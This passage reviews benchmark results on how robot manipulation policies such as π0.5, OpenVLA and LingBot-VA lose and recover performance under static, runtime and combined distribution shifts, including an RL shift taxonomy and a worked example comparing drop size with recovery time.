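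All 17 policies did worse under shift. The average drop was 32 percentage points for static shifts and 26.5 for runtime shifts. The table shows success rates in percent for six of the policies. The worst-category figure is the lowest of six averages, each covering one type of static shift.

| Policy | No shift | Static shifts | Worst static category | Runtime shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5 | 68.7 | 35.7 | 81.8 |
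| FastWAM | 97.8 | 55.9 | 2.8 | 70.1 |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 0.0 | 76.9 |
| X-VLA | 95.0 | 61.2 | 42.1 | 66.0 |
| π0.5 | 93.3 | 66.7 | 0.8 | 73.8 |
| OpenVLA | 64.6 | 33.9 | 0.0 | 36.4 |

Performance without a shift is enough to tell weak policies from strong ones, but it doesn't reliably predict how the strong ones rank under shift. FastWAM beats π0.5 in normal conditions but loses to it under both kinds of shift. MolmoAct2 has the highest average under static shifts but fails every time in one category. X-VLA averages 10 points lower, but its lowest category score is the highest among all 17 policies.

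A robot's results when conditions change before a task starts don't predict well how it will do when they change mid-task. When experimenters moved an object's target location, LingBot-VA succeeded 56.7% of the time if the move came before the start and 29.2% if it came mid-task. When they changed the camera view, it succeeded 6.3% of the time if the change came before the start and 60.8% if it came mid-task. By the time the view changes mid-task, the robot may already have done the hardest part with a normal view.

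Some combinations of shifts lowered success rates far more than the individual shifts did. π0.5 succeeded 70% of the time under one shift and 92.5% under another. If the two shifts caused failures independently, it would succeed about 65% of the time under both, but it succeeded only 12.5% of the time. All five policies tested on this combination scored between 9% and 13%, close to the 12.5% that a policy would score by always solving one of the eight test tasks and always failing the other seven. An evaluator should check that those seven tasks are still possible under the combined shifts before concluding that all five policies are fragile.

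Further training on five types of shift raised π0.5's average success rate on new tasks under those shifts from 47.9% to 70.1%. Most of the gain came from obstacles, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. Success under the other four types rose by 2 to 13 percentage points. The tests used the same types of shift as the training, so the result doesn't indicate how the policy would handle a type of shift it wasn't trained on.

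### Loss of performance and speed of recovery

A success rate measured at the end of a task reflects both the harm done by a change and the agent's ability to recover from it. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* offers some evidence on recovery from runtime shifts. When the experimenters paused the robot after the change, four of five policies improved by 19 to 28 points, to within about 3 points of their normal success rates. The fifth, OpenVLA-OFT, got worse by 16 points. Replaying movements from an undisturbed run lowered the average for all five. For the four that improved, much of the loss seems to come from continuing to act at the wrong moment. A deployed robot would have to detect the change before it could pause.

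These policies don't learn during the test, but a reinforcement learning agent can continue to adapt over many tasks. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift by what changes and when. The change can affect the starting situation, what the agent observes, how its policy produces actions, how the environment responds, or what earns a reward. It can happen between training and use, during use, or both.

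Wibowo and colleagues' framework reports the immediate effect of a shift separately from adaptation. A shift adaptation score combines performance before the shift, after it and at the end with recovery time and the amount recovered. When they compared three standard learning algorithms in small grid worlds, the ranking depended on which component changed. A combined score is convenient, but like a combination of mean and variance, it builds in a judgement about how much each part matters.

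Suppose two agents both succeed on 90% of tasks. After a shift, one falls to 40% and the other to 70%. Both recover at a steady rate, the first over 10 tasks and the second over 100. The first has about 2.5 extra failures in total and the second about 10, so the agent with the larger drop fails less overall. If a new shift came every 10 tasks and put the agents back at 40% and 70% each time, the first would average about 65% and the second about 71%. To choose between them, an evaluator needs the size of the drop, the recovery time and the likely interval between shifts.
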